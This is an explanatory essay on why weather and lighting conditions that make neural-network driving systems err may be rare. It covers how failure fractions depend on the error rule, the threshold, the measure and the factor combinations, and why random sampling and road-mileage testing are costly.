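# Why the environmental conditions that make learned driving systems fail may be rare and hard to find

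## The claim and the terms it uses

A learned driving system is software that does some or all of the driving using neural networks trained on recorded data. The networks learn what a wet road looks like from examples in that data, not from rules written by engineers. Testers then have to find out how the system handles weather and light that the data hardly covered, since it may steer well in most conditions but badly in a few.

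Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) conjectured why these conditions might be hard to find. In *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, a Nanjing University paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they wrote that the conditions in which a system is more prone to error "may be corner cases and only occupy a small fraction of the whole" space of conditions. (DNN stands for deep neural network.) The remark ends a list of obstacles in their introduction, and they repeat it almost word for word when explaining why TACTIC, their testing method, relies on search. Both versions include "may", and neither comes with a number or a citation, so the remark gives a reason to build a search method but doesn't show that such conditions are rare.

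### Conditions and scenes

An environmental condition is one specific state of weather, light and road surface. Rain is a type that includes a huge number of conditions because, as Li and colleagues point out, the amount of rain and the light both vary. For example, a drizzle at noon and a downpour at dusk are different conditions. The experiments by Li and colleagues cover five types: night, sunshine, rain, snow in daytime and snow at night.

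The condition space is the set of all conditions that a tester considers. In a simulator, the available settings define it. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, lists 14 numeric settings in its source file *WeatherParameters.h*, so a condition is a list of 14 numbers. The settings include cloudiness, precipitation, fog density and wetness, each from 0 to 100, and the height of the sun, from −90 to 90 degrees. Testers often narrow the space to a system's operational design domain, which *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines as the subset of a vehicle's possible surroundings in which engineers have designed the system to work safely. If a car's domain excludes snow, its condition space is smaller, so any fraction of that space has a different denominator.

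The driving scene is what stays the same when the condition changes, such as the bend in the road, the lane markings and the trees on the verge. In a simulator, the tester can keep the road and add fog. Doing this with real footage requires an image-generating network. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called MUNIT, which splits an image into a content code for its spatial layout and a style code for how that layout looks. Given the content code of a sunny street and a style code from the rainy domain, MUNIT generates the same street in rain, and a different style code changes how the rain looks. Li and colleagues treat each style code, or style vector, as one environmental condition. They apply the same vector to every image in a test set of 5,614 driving scenes released by the online school Udacity, so that all the scenes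 have as nearly the same weather as the network can manage.

### What counts as an error

Applying four conditions to 5,614 scenes produces 22,456 images, and a search goes through many more. That is too many for anyone to label each with the correct steering angle, so testers need an oracle, which in software testing means a rule for deciding whether a result counts as an error.

The three systems that Li and colleagues studied take images from a camera on the car and return a steering angle. An altered image shows the same road as the original, so the system ought to steer in about the same way. Under a rule that Li and colleagues adopted from earlier work on driving tests, the system passes if |θo − θt| < ε, where θo is its steering angle for the original image, θt is its angle for the altered one, and ε is an error bound that the tester picks. They report results for bounds of 10, 20,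 30 and 40 degrees.

The rule is very easy to apply, but it can miss real errors and report false ones. Because it compares the system only with itself, a system that steers toward the ditch in both sunshine and rain passes the test. If the image network has smudged a lane marking, the tester records a driving error when the fault is in the image. Li and colleagues suggest extending the rule to braking, counting an error whenever the system brakes in one version of a scene but not the other. That seems less reliable, because a careful driver may well brake in a downpour where they wouldn't on a dry road.

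### From a failing image to a critical condition

A critical condition is an environmental condition under which the system makes errors across many different scenes. Because those scenes have little in common except the condition, the errors suggest that the condition is responsible. A single failing image is weak evidence of this, since the system may have misread a shadow across one bend and might handle the same rain without trouble elsewhere.

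Li and colleagues leave the second idea comparative: critical conditions are those in which the system is "more prone to errors". In practice their method returns four conditions for each weather type, each the end point of a search that has stopped improving. That is enough for finding bad weather, but a fraction of a space needs a line between what is in and what is out. For a fixed set of n scenes, let

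e(c) = (number of scenes in which the system errs under condition c) / n.

A condition c is critical if e(c) > t, for some threshold t that the tester chooses. With 5,614 scenes and t = 0.2, for instance, a condition is critical once the system errs in 1,123 of them. The failure region is the set of all critical conditions, and the failure fraction p is the share of the condition space that the failure region fills:

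p = share of the condition space in which e(c) > t.

The conjecture, put this way, is that p is small.

Software testers have worked with a similar pair of ideas for decades. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines a program's failure rate as the proportion of all possible inputs that cause failure, and *VPP-ART* (2021), which describes a faster variant of the same testing technique, calls the set of those inputs the failure region. Before they start, testers know neither the failure rate nor the failure pattern, meaning where the failure-causing inputs lie and what shape they form. A single input to an ordinary program either causes a failure or does not, but a driving system can fail in some scenes and pass in others under the same weather condition, so the definition of p needs a threshold that the older definition did not.

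A critical condition, in the sense used here, is one with many errors, whether or not they lead to harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, instead uses "critical scenario" only for situations that carry a potential risk of harm. It also describes how much else has to go wrong before an error causes an injury. Sudden glare, for example, may cause a camera-based detector to miss the vehicle ahead in one frame. The object-tracking software downstream will very likely make up for the missed detection, and if it does not, harm still depends on the traffic situation, such as a short distance to the car in front at highway speed.

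The size of p depends on the error rule, the threshold and the way of measuring share. Changing the error rule alone can greatly change the count. Li and colleagues drew rain conditions at random and tested a steering network called Dave-orig on 22,456 images. With the error bound at 10 degrees, they counted on average about 1,485 errors, or 6.6 percent. With the bound at 20 degrees, they counted about 45 errors, or 0.2 percent, for the same network and images.

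The threshold t also affects the size of the failure region. At t = 0, a single error among thousands of scenes makes a condition critical, so a mediocre system might have a failure region that covers nearly all conditions. As t approaches 1, the region shrinks towards nothing. A report that critical conditions are rare is therefore not very informative unless it gives ε and t.

### Corner cases and edge cases

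The conjecture has a part about size and a part about place, and the part about place relies on the term "edge case", which the field uses loosely. In their survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) report that a unified definition is hard to find and that writers often use the term interchangeably with "corner case". Authors who separate the two mostly agree that an edge case involves a single factor and a corner case involves a combination. Exceptionally low visibility is an edge case. The survey's example of a corner case is moderate rain combined with a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking.

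Definitions differ on whether each condition in the combination must itself be unusual. In the example above, every condition is normal and only the combination is rare. Phil Koopman, a long-standing researcher on self-driving safety, also defined corner cases as combinations of normal operating parameters in an earlier definition that appears in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), though the conditions in his example (an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway) are not all clearly normal. A footnote in his later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives nearly the opposite definition, describing a corner case as two or more values that each run into an edge case at the same time.

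The British Standards Institution (BSI) has also changed its definition of "corner case". According to the version history in BSI's *Corner case* (2020), the January 2020 definition said that each value was within the system's capabilities and only the combination posed a challenge. By April 2023, the definition in BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023) was "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values", which leaves open whether the values themselves are rare or only their combination is. A note under "edge case" in the same vocabulary supports the reading that the values are rare.

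Machine-learning researchers tend to define corner cases relative to the training data instead. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as a sample whose probability under the training data is close to zero. Weather can produce one by changing the look of the whole image while the objects in it stay familiar. Fog is therefore a corner case for a network trained only on clear days, but it stops being one as soon as the developers add fog to the training set. In his essay, Koopman similarly defines edge cases as whatever the training data under-represents, even if it is common in the world. He adds that if a vehicle with no equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case.

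That last step may be good engineering discipline, but it would ruin the conjecture as something to test. If every error is an edge case by definition, the discovery that errors happen in edge cases tells nobody anything. The conjecture needs a sense of "corner case" that mentions neither failure nor training, so that it could turn out false. From here on, a corner case is a condition in which several factors take unusual values at once, as when dense fog, a very low sun and standing water coincide. This is close to the BSI wording of 2023, read in the light of its note. (Li and colleagues also speak of the "corner-case regions" of a neuron, by which they mean output values outside the range that the neuron produced on the training data. Those have no direct connection with weather.)

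Under this definition, one part of the conjecture can be true without the other. Suppose a system fails whenever fog density exceeds 97 on CARLA's scale, at any hour and on any surface. Its failure region is small if every setting counts equally, but most of that region is not a corner, because fog density alone causes the failure.

### Three readings of "small fraction"

What "a fraction of a space" means depends on how the space is measured. Three measures are relevant here, and each gives the phrase a different meaning.

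On the simplest reading, the claim means that critical conditions take up a small share of the simulator's possible settings. The tester counts every combination of settings equally, and p is the volume of the failure region divided by the volume of the box that contains all the combinations. The limits of the box are partly arbitrary. In CARLA, the slider for fog distance stops at 1,000, but the code sets no upper limit, so the tester's choice of maximum changes p. The box also contains weather that does not occur. *Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) lists constraints that a realistic simulation should respect: high wind limits fog density, and thick fog or cloud limits the light. A tester who ignores these constraints gives bright sunshine in dense, windblown fog the same weight as realistic weather.

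The phrase can also mean that critical conditions have low probability in a learned code. This is probably closest to what Li and colleagues meant, at least the second time they make the remark, because they are discussing MUNIT's style space there. A style vector can in principle take any values, so volume isn't a useful measure. The natural measure is the distribution from which MUNIT draws its styles. Huang and colleagues use a standard Gaussian, in which each number in the vector varies independently around zero and large values are rare. On this reading, p is the chance that a random draw lands in the failure region.

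Huang and colleagues prove that, if training reaches its optimum, the styles of the training images follow the same Gaussian. That chance would then represent a share of the training images, so a region of the code with a probability of 1 percent would correspond to 1 percent of them. Li and colleagues gathered their images from YouTube, and the videos in their reference list include a night drive through Los Angeles and an hour of rain on a car roof. A style that is rare in the code is therefore rare in footage of that kind, and the weather in that footage may differ from the weather on any given road.

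The remaining reading concerns exposure, meaning how often a condition occurs in real driving. Here p is small if vehicles spend few hours in critical conditions. This reading and the settings reading can give different results for night driving, because half the range of CARLA's sun-height setting lies below the horizon, whatever share of traffic moves after dark. Exposure matters most for accidents, though a tester using a simulator encounters the other two readings first. *The missing link* (2021), a safety argument for the perception software in automated vehicles, proposes upper and lower bounds on how often each condition occurs, with figures for precipitation, visibility and sunlight from weather bureaus. These frequencies vary with geography, so the same software can have different failure fractions in Phoenix and Bergen.

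## How a failure region comes to be small

A failure region could be small for two reasons. First, a failure may require several factors to have bad values at once, which happens in few conditions. Second, developers may have already fixed the failures that occur in common conditions, leaving those in conditions that the training data hardly cover. Both are plausible, but how much either one reduces p depends on how the tester measures p.

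### Failures that need several factors at once

Suppose a system fails only when fog, darkness, rain and standing water are each in the worst tenth of their range. If the four factors vary independently, the failure fraction is the product of the four shares:

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

If a system fails only when four independent factors each fall within a particular tenth of their range, the failure region covers one condition in 10,000. More generally, if k independent factors must each fall within a share q of their range, the region covers a share p = q^k of all conditions. When q is a tenth, each further requirement makes the region ten times smaller.

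The requirements don't have to be extreme for this to work. Take a camera that loses the lane in glare. In CARLA's settings, suppose this happens when the sun is between 0 and 10 degrees above the horizon and within 15 degrees of the direction of travel, the road's wetness is above 70 so that it reflects the light, and cloudiness is below 20. (The limits are only illustrative.) Then

p = (10/180) × (30/360) × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.00028,

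or about one condition in 3,600, although each requirement on its own holds in more than 5 percent of settings. A clear sky isn't even unusual, so this region is very small without being much of a corner.

The calculation applies to one road. In a test set whose roads point in every direction, the car faces the sun in only about a twelfth of the scenes, so the error share e(c) is about 0.08. With a threshold of t = 0.2, no glare condition counts as critical, even though the system loses the lane every time it drives into the sun on a wet road. Averaging over scenes can hide a failure that depends on both the weather and the direction of the road.

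The product rule also assumes that the factors are independent. Setting each simulator slider at random makes them independent, so the rule is exact when it is used to calculate a share of simulator settings. In real weather, factors can depend on each other. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing obstacle detection for trains, gives the example of lightning and storms, which can occur separately but often occur together. Risk models often leave out this kind of dependence.

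The effect on p can be very large. Suppose that storms fill 5 percent of all hours, and that during a storm each of four factors has an 80 percent chance of being in its worst tenth. Outside storms the chance is about 6.3 percent, which keeps the overall figure for each factor at 10 percent. The chance that all four are in their worst tenth together is then

0.05 × 0.8⁴ + 0.95 × 0.063⁴ ≈ 0.02,

which is about 200 times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives. Dependence can also work the other way. The cloud that wets a road usually hides the sun as well, so a wet road under a clear sky is probably rarer than the two separate shares suggest. For some drivers, though, glare is more common than the product implies: someone who commutes east in the morning and west in the evening faces a low sun in both directions for part of the year.

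In a learned code, it is hard to work out how rare a combination of conditions is by multiplying their separate probabilities. The numbers in a MUNIT style vector vary independently, but they do not correspond to fog, rain and sun height. Li and colleagues point out that a style vector may encode a mixture of light effects, rain and cloud patterns. A storm that takes four sliders to set in CARLA might lie along a single direction in the code, and it would then be far less rare there than in the simulator.

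Many testers say they have too few such combinations. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driving systems or study how to test them, 59 percent of them at research institutes. When follow-up questions asked about weaknesses in current testing, 58.90 percent of responses mentioned a lack of diverse corner cases, and 50.68 percent mentioned the gap between simulation and real roads. (The 58.90 percent fits 43 of 73 responses, but the paper reports only 27 follow-up participants, so each presumably answered several questions.) One respondent wanted a scenario in which a car is driving fast through heavy fog at night when a black animal crosses the road. Another wanted pedestrians who suddenly cross in a blizzard.

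These answers are evidence of which tests people lack, and only indirectly of where systems fail. Liao and colleagues also define corner cases as extreme or rare scenarios in which a system may make wrong decisions, so rarity is part of their definition. Both examples also add an event to the weather. The animal and the pedestrians are part of the scene, so they make a dangerous encounter rarer without making the failure region smaller. The same is true of the dangerous traffic that turns a glare error into an injury in the account by Zhang and colleagues. The need for several conditions to occur together therefore explains why harm is rare better than it explains why errors are rare.

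### Why rare combinations can add up

With more factors, any given combination becomes rarer, but there are also more combinations. If a tester considers ten independent factors, the chance that at least one of them is in its worst tenth is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

So about 65 percent of conditions are unusual in some respect. The size of the failure region depends on how many of these unusual conditions the system can handle. Suppose it fails when any four of the ten factors are in their worst tenth, rather than only when four particular ones are. There are 210 ways to choose four factors from ten, and p rises from 0.0001 to about 0.013. If any two are enough, p is about 0.26. A tester who finds one rare failing combination can't conclude that failing conditions are rare, because there may be hundreds of others like it.

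A failure that requires only one factor can fill a large region. If dense fog alone makes the camera fail, the failure region includes every sun height, rain level and road surface, and p is the share of the fog scale that counts as dense.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether failures need one factor or several. The researchers, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used CARLA to simulate a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction of the sign, which gave 972 scenarios. Five object-detection networks looked for the sign. A scenario counted as a pass if the networks' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign,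 its stopping distance on a dry road.

Many of the scenarios went well. Among the weather factors, fog and a low sun degraded performance the most, and the YOLOv8 detector was least consistent in dense fog combined with darkness. On this grid, the highest fog level makes up a third of the scenarios, and that level combined with darkness makes up a ninth. Neither fraction is small, but no single level can make up a small fraction of a grid with only three levels per factor.

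The individual cases are more informative, and they support the idea that failure takes a combination of conditions less than one might expect. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the networks' average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only below 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance at night, under heavy cloud with moderate rain and fog, it passed 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres. The worse conditions delayed detection by about two metres, but the ambulance caused the failure even in clear weather.

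Vassilev and colleagues ran a second set of experiments with harsher settings. One combined full cloud, full rain, fog at 57 percent and a sun only 10 degrees high with a tree that partly covered the sign. At the stopping distance, confidence was about 0.70, much closer to passing than on the clear day with the ambulance, although it fluctuated widely afterwards. Because they chose these cases as illustrations, the results can't be used to estimate what share of conditions fail, but they suggest that one non-weather factor can matter more than four weather factors.

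### What training leaves behind

The second reason to expect a small failure region is that developers work on failures in the order they meet them. A car that misreads lane markings in ordinary drizzle will do so often, so engineers will collect drizzle footage and retrain the network. The failures that remain tend to occur in conditions with little training data. Failures that require a combination of conditions are especially likely to remain. If four factors are independent, a set of a million training images contains about 100,000 with any given factor in its worst tenth, but only about 100 with all four in their worst tenths.

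Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the remaining failures also become harder to learn from. A network learns by repeatedly using batches of data to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Suppose only a share ρ of the data, the rare dangerous events, carries useful information, and the contributions from the rest average out to zero. An estimate from all the data then has the same average as one that keeps only the contributions from the rare events, but at least 1/ρ times the variance. If one sample in a million is useful, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the noise obscures the useful signal.

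The result also assumes that the size of a sample's contribution doesn't depend on whether the event is rare. Liu and Feng expect this to hold approximately at the start of training. They point out that a safer system produces fewer dangerous events to learn from, so each improvement makes the next one harder. Standard methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1 between common and rare classes, but in safety-critical driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1.

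This argument supports a small p when p is measured by exposure, since failures survive in conditions where cars seldom drive. It doesn't imply that failures fill a small share of a simulator's settings. A developer who has collected all their data in a desert city has almost no footage of snow, fog or standing water, and those conditions together may fill most of the box of settings. The region in which the network has learned nothing useful grows as the data gets thinner. Liu and Feng's rare events also include unfamiliar objects and unpredictable pedestrian movements, so their argument is about driving in general, with weather as one factor.

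It also assumes that somebody has done the repair work. *DeepTest* (2017), which introduced an early tool for testing driving networks with altered images, reports thousands of errors in three top-performing networks from a Udacity competition, under ordinary conditions such as rain, fog and blurring. However, the networks were competition entries rather than products, and Li and colleagues consider the tool's altered images unrealistic, so some of the errors may come from the images. A count of failing images is also not enough to tell how many separate conditions were critical. Still, developers have to make the failure region small, and it may not be small in a system that has just finished its first round of training.

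### How the measure changes the fraction

Even when a tester knows exactly which conditions cause failure, p can be large or small depending on the scale used to measure them. Let k be the density of fog, measured by how strongly it weakens light per metre. Visibility, the greatest distance at which a driver can still see a dark object, is commonly approximated as V = 3/k metres. As k rises from 0.003 to 0.1, visibility falls from 1,000 metres to 30. Suppose a system fails whenever visibility is below 60 metres, or equivalently, whenever k is above 0.05.

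A tester who samples density uniformly gets

p = (0.1 − 0.05) / (0.1 − 0.003) ≈ 0.52,

while a tester who samples visibility uniformly gets

p = (60 − 30) / (1,000 − 30) ≈ 0.03.

The system and its failures are the same in both calculations. Half of the density scale corresponds to 30 metres of the visibility scale, so the tester who samples density finds that failure is common in fog, while the tester who samples visibility finds that it is rare. If both sampled the logarithm of their quantity instead, they would agree on about 0.20. None of these figures is the correct one, so a reported p for fog is of little use to a reader without the scale.

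Rain has the same problem, and a simulator's nominal intensity also may not match any particular real rainfall. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which proposes a way to judge how credible simulated rain is, describes physical test sites including CARISSMA, which can produce up to about 104 millimetres of rain an hour. A tester who sampled that range uniformly would run about 90 percent of the tests in rain above 10 millimetres an hour, which is already heavy. A system that failed only in such rain would have a p of 0.9 at the test site and a tiny p on most roads.

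Wiesbrock shows the effect of the test mix with an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86 percent. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, accuracy is 90.7 percent. The same system therefore fails on 6, 14 or 9.3 percent of tests. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities of occurrence to the operational design domain, including the dependences between them, and drawing tests accordingly. Using exposure as the measure in this way makes sense for predicting performance in service. It makes less sense for finding failures, because most tests would then cover ordinary weather.

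The error bound and the threshold t matter as much as the scale, because raising either can only shrink the failure region or leave it unchanged.

Li and colleagues published counts of failing images, but these counts also limit how many of the conditions they tested could be critical. They tested forty random conditions for each weather type, in ten runs of four. On snowy nights, at a bound of 40 degrees, the network Dave-orig averaged 72.5 errors per run, or 725 in all. A single critical condition would need at least 1,123 errors at t = 0.2, so none of the forty was critical. At a bound of 10 degrees, the network made 73,234 errors in all. At least seven of the forty conditions must have been critical to produce that total, even if every critical condition failed in all 5,614 scenes and every other condition fell just short of the threshold.

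The same reasoning gives these ranges for the number of critical conditions among the forty:

| Weather type | 10° bound | 20° bound | 30° bound | 40° bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0–26 | 0–2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunshine | 0–11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0–13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow in daytime | 0–32 | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow at night | 7–40 | 0–23 | 0–6 | 0 |

For this network, the conjecture looks right in most weather with bounds of 30 or 40 degrees, although forty draws could easily miss a region that fills one or two percent of the code. It looks wrong on snowy nights with a bound of 10 degrees, since at least a sixth of the random conditions were critical.

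### One region or many

Two failure regions of the same size can have very different shapes. On a grid of 100 fog densities by 100 sun heights, two systems might each fail in 100 of the 10,000 cells, with the failures forming a single ten-by-ten block in one system and scattered singly across the grid in the other. In both cases p is 0.01, and a tester who draws cells at random has the same chance of hitting a failure on each draw.

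The two systems are very different for a tester who does more than sample at random. A regular grid of tests spaced ten cells apart is certain to hit the block but may miss every scattered cell. Most neighbours of a failing cell in the block also fail, so a tester who finds one failure there can trace the block's edges and probably identify a cause. Finding a scattered failure doesn't help the tester locate the next one. Failures in the block are also easier to fix, because developers can collect data for one kind of weather.

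The shape of a failure region depends on what causes the failure. A failure caused by one factor fills a slab that runs across the whole space, while one that requires four particular factors to each be in their worst tenth fills a single box at a corner. If any four of ten factors can combine to cause a failure in this way, the region consists of 210 overlapping boxes at different corners. Irregularities in what the network has learned could also produce failures with no simple pattern. In one of the rainy-night tests by Vassilev and colleagues, the networks' average confidence rose to about 0.68 as the car approached the sign, fell to about 0.55 three metres later, and then rose past 0.75. These changes came with distance rather than weather, but they suggest that confidence might also change unevenly as fog steadily thickens.

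When there are many factors, a region can be tiny by volume and still include a wide range of fog, rain and sun heights. In a space of ten factors, a cube-shaped region that fills only 0.0001 of the volume covers about 40 percent of the range of every factor, because 0.4 to the tenth power is about 0.0001.

The shape of a failure region also determines whether it helps to divide the space into groups, such as "snow at night", and test each separately. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) works through both extremes. If failures are spread evenly, so that the chance of finding one is the same in every group, the division makes no difference. If they all lie in one group, the result depends on how many groups there are. Suppose the failing group makes up 1 percent of real driving and every group gets the same number of tests. With ten groups, the failing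 group gets 10 percent of the tests, ten times as many as it would if the tester sampled by exposure. With 1,000 groups, it gets 0.1 percent, a tenth as many as it would if the tester sampled by exposure.

Wiesbrock recommends dividing the domain into groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. A few well-placed divisions would be enough for a single block of failures, but scattered failures would require groups almost as small as the failures themselves, and a tester would need to know where the failures were to define those groups.

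## What random sampling costs

The simplest way to look for critical conditions is to draw conditions at random and test each one. This requires no theory about where failures lie. The expected number of tests needed to find the first failure depends only on p, the probability that a randomly drawn condition causes a failure, and not on the shape of the failure region. That number rises quickly as p shrinks.

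### Waiting for the first failure

Each draw misses the failure region with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them miss is

(1 − p)^n,

and the average wait for the first hit is 1/p draws. In the earlier example of a failure that needs four factors in their worst tenths, p was 0.0001, so the wait averages 10,000 tests. That average is a poor budget, because a tester who stops there still has a 37 percent chance of having found nothing. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, the tester needs

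n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 29,956 tests.

Each of these tests covers a whole condition, so testing 29,956 conditions on the 5,614 scenes that Li and colleagues used would require about 168 million images. A tester could avoid most of them by first trying each condition on a few dozen scenes, but might misjudge conditions close to the threshold.

Random sampling works well when p is large. For Dave-orig on snowy nights, at least seven of forty random conditions were critical at the 10-degree bound, so a tester needs fewer than six draws on average to find one and has little need for a more sophisticated method.

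In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) ran about 800 million random simulations over three weeks and got only 5,020 collisions to study. Each simulation had a car cross an intersection while another vehicle approached, with random errors in the car's measurements of that vehicle's position and speed. They could run about 440 simulations a second because each one tracked only positions and speeds, with no camera images. At one minute per test on a single machine, 800 million tests would take about 1,500 years.

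Random sampling also keeps returning the most common failures. Wang and colleagues first tried to train one model to generate failures for all four directions the other vehicle could come from. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent, so they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the other kinds.

### Estimating the failure fraction

One hit proves that a failure region exists but says little about its size. The natural estimate of p is the share of draws that fail. Its standard error, as a fraction of p itself, is

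relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np)).

*Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, gives the relative error for a single draw as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of failure, and notes that the required sample grows in proportion to the square of this error. For a relative error of 10 percent, a tester needs n = (1 − p)/(0.01p) tests, which is 999,900 when p = 0.0001. For any small p, the tester needs to see about 100 failures.

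| Failure fraction p | Average wait for one failure | Tests for a 95% chance of one failure | Tests to estimate p within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 999,900 |

All three costs grow roughly as 1/p. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) says this growth is why engineers turn to methods that need fewer runs of the full model.

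When failures are rare, random sampling with too few tests usually estimates the probability of failure as exactly zero, and someone who looked at only one run would probably conclude that the system never fails. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) reports repeated random simulations of a structure that seldom fails. With 4,000 samples per run, 96.7 percent of the runs contained no failures, and with 16,000 samples, 70 percent still contained none.

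### What a run without failures proves

A clean run does set a limit on p. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is the value of p at which n misses in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

So after 3,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 0.001, and after 30,000, that it is below about 0.0001. The 95 percent describes how often the method works. If p were above the limit, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

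A small random sample gives only a loose upper limit on p. Li and colleagues tested forty random rain conditions and found none that were critical for Dave-orig with a 20-degree bound and t = 0.2. This puts p below about 7 percent for rain. Forty random draws would still miss a critical region filling 2 percent of the code 45 percent of the time.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. The system in the earlier example fails whenever visibility drops below 60 metres. A tester who draws visibility uniformly between 30 and 1,000 metres has about a one-in-five chance of seeing no failures in 50 tests. A tester who draws fog density uniformly over the same range of fog will almost certainly see a failure within ten tests. If the first tester sees no failures and reports that p is below 6 percent, that is correct when visibility is drawn uniformly but wrong when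 density is, because p is then 52 percent.

Changing the software also undermines the result. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* notes that the usual models assume a constant chance of failure, which may not hold once developers update the system or its surroundings change. Strictly, a run without failures applies only to the software version tested. The paper also describes how checking a simulator against road data can mislead. If failures are very rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so it will agree with a simulator that wrongly produces none.

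### Why a grid does not help

Testing the condition space systematically to avoid this uncertainty is practical only when there are few factors. A full grid of six factors at ten levels each has 10⁶ conditions, which would take about 694 days at one minute per test, or 17 hours with a thousand simulators running in parallel. CARLA has 14 weather settings, and a grid with ten levels of each would have 10¹⁴ conditions and take about 190 million years on one machine.

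Even a complete grid can miss a large failure region. Ten evenly spaced sun heights between −90 and 90 degrees are 20 degrees apart, so two neighboring levels are −10 and 10. If a system fails whenever the sun is between 0 and 9 degrees above the horizon, the failure region covers 5 percent of the settings, but none of the grid's million tests falls in it. Random sampling would take 20 tests on average to find a failure.

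Adding a level between each pair would catch this failure, but it would raise the total to 19⁶, or about 47 million tests, which would take roughly 90 years at a minute each. A tester could add levels only near the horizon, but would have to know in advance that low sun is a problem.

A grid can give a guarantee if the error share e(c) changes slowly enough from one condition to the next, because each test then limits the values e(c) can take at nearby untested conditions. In an early version of their article, Liu and Feng give the standard number of tests for such a guarantee as on the order of (1/ε)^d, for d factors and an accuracy of ε. This number grows exponentially with the number of factors. With random sampling, the wait depends only on p, so extra factors lengthen it only if they make the failure region smaller.

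### The same calculation in miles

Road testing is a form of random sampling in which traffic and weather choose the conditions. The mileage argument goes back to 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They treated each mile as a trial that either passes or fails. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

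n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

The formula for a clean run also works with miles in place of tests. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

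Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it were only 5 percent lower, the test would need 215 billion miles.

More common events need far fewer test miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and matching that rate takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months for the fleet of 100. The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) took their benchmark from New York's medallion taxis, which had seven crashes involving death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. They estimated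 that matching that record would take at least three times that distance, or about 400 million miles of testing. The 13,437 taxis drive about 941 million miles a year, so a test fleet that drove as much would finish in about five months.

But those miles would be weak evidence of safety in any particular weather. Suppose one mile in a thousand is in dense fog. Then 275 million miles without a death include 275,000 in fog, which on their own show only that the death rate in fog is below about 1.09 per 100,000 miles. That limit is a thousand times higher than the overall one. A car could be far more dangerous than a human driver in fog and still have a good chance of passing the overall test.

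The miles may not be independent trials either. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it is questionable to treat failures as random and independent, because all copies of a system have identical software defects. A thousand cars driving through the same snowstorm also provide much less information about snow than a thousand cars in separate storms.

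The statistical difficulty is older than self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour prompted their 1993 paper on the subject. A failure-free run long enough to show that a system meets such a requirement would last 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

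### A few hazards or very many

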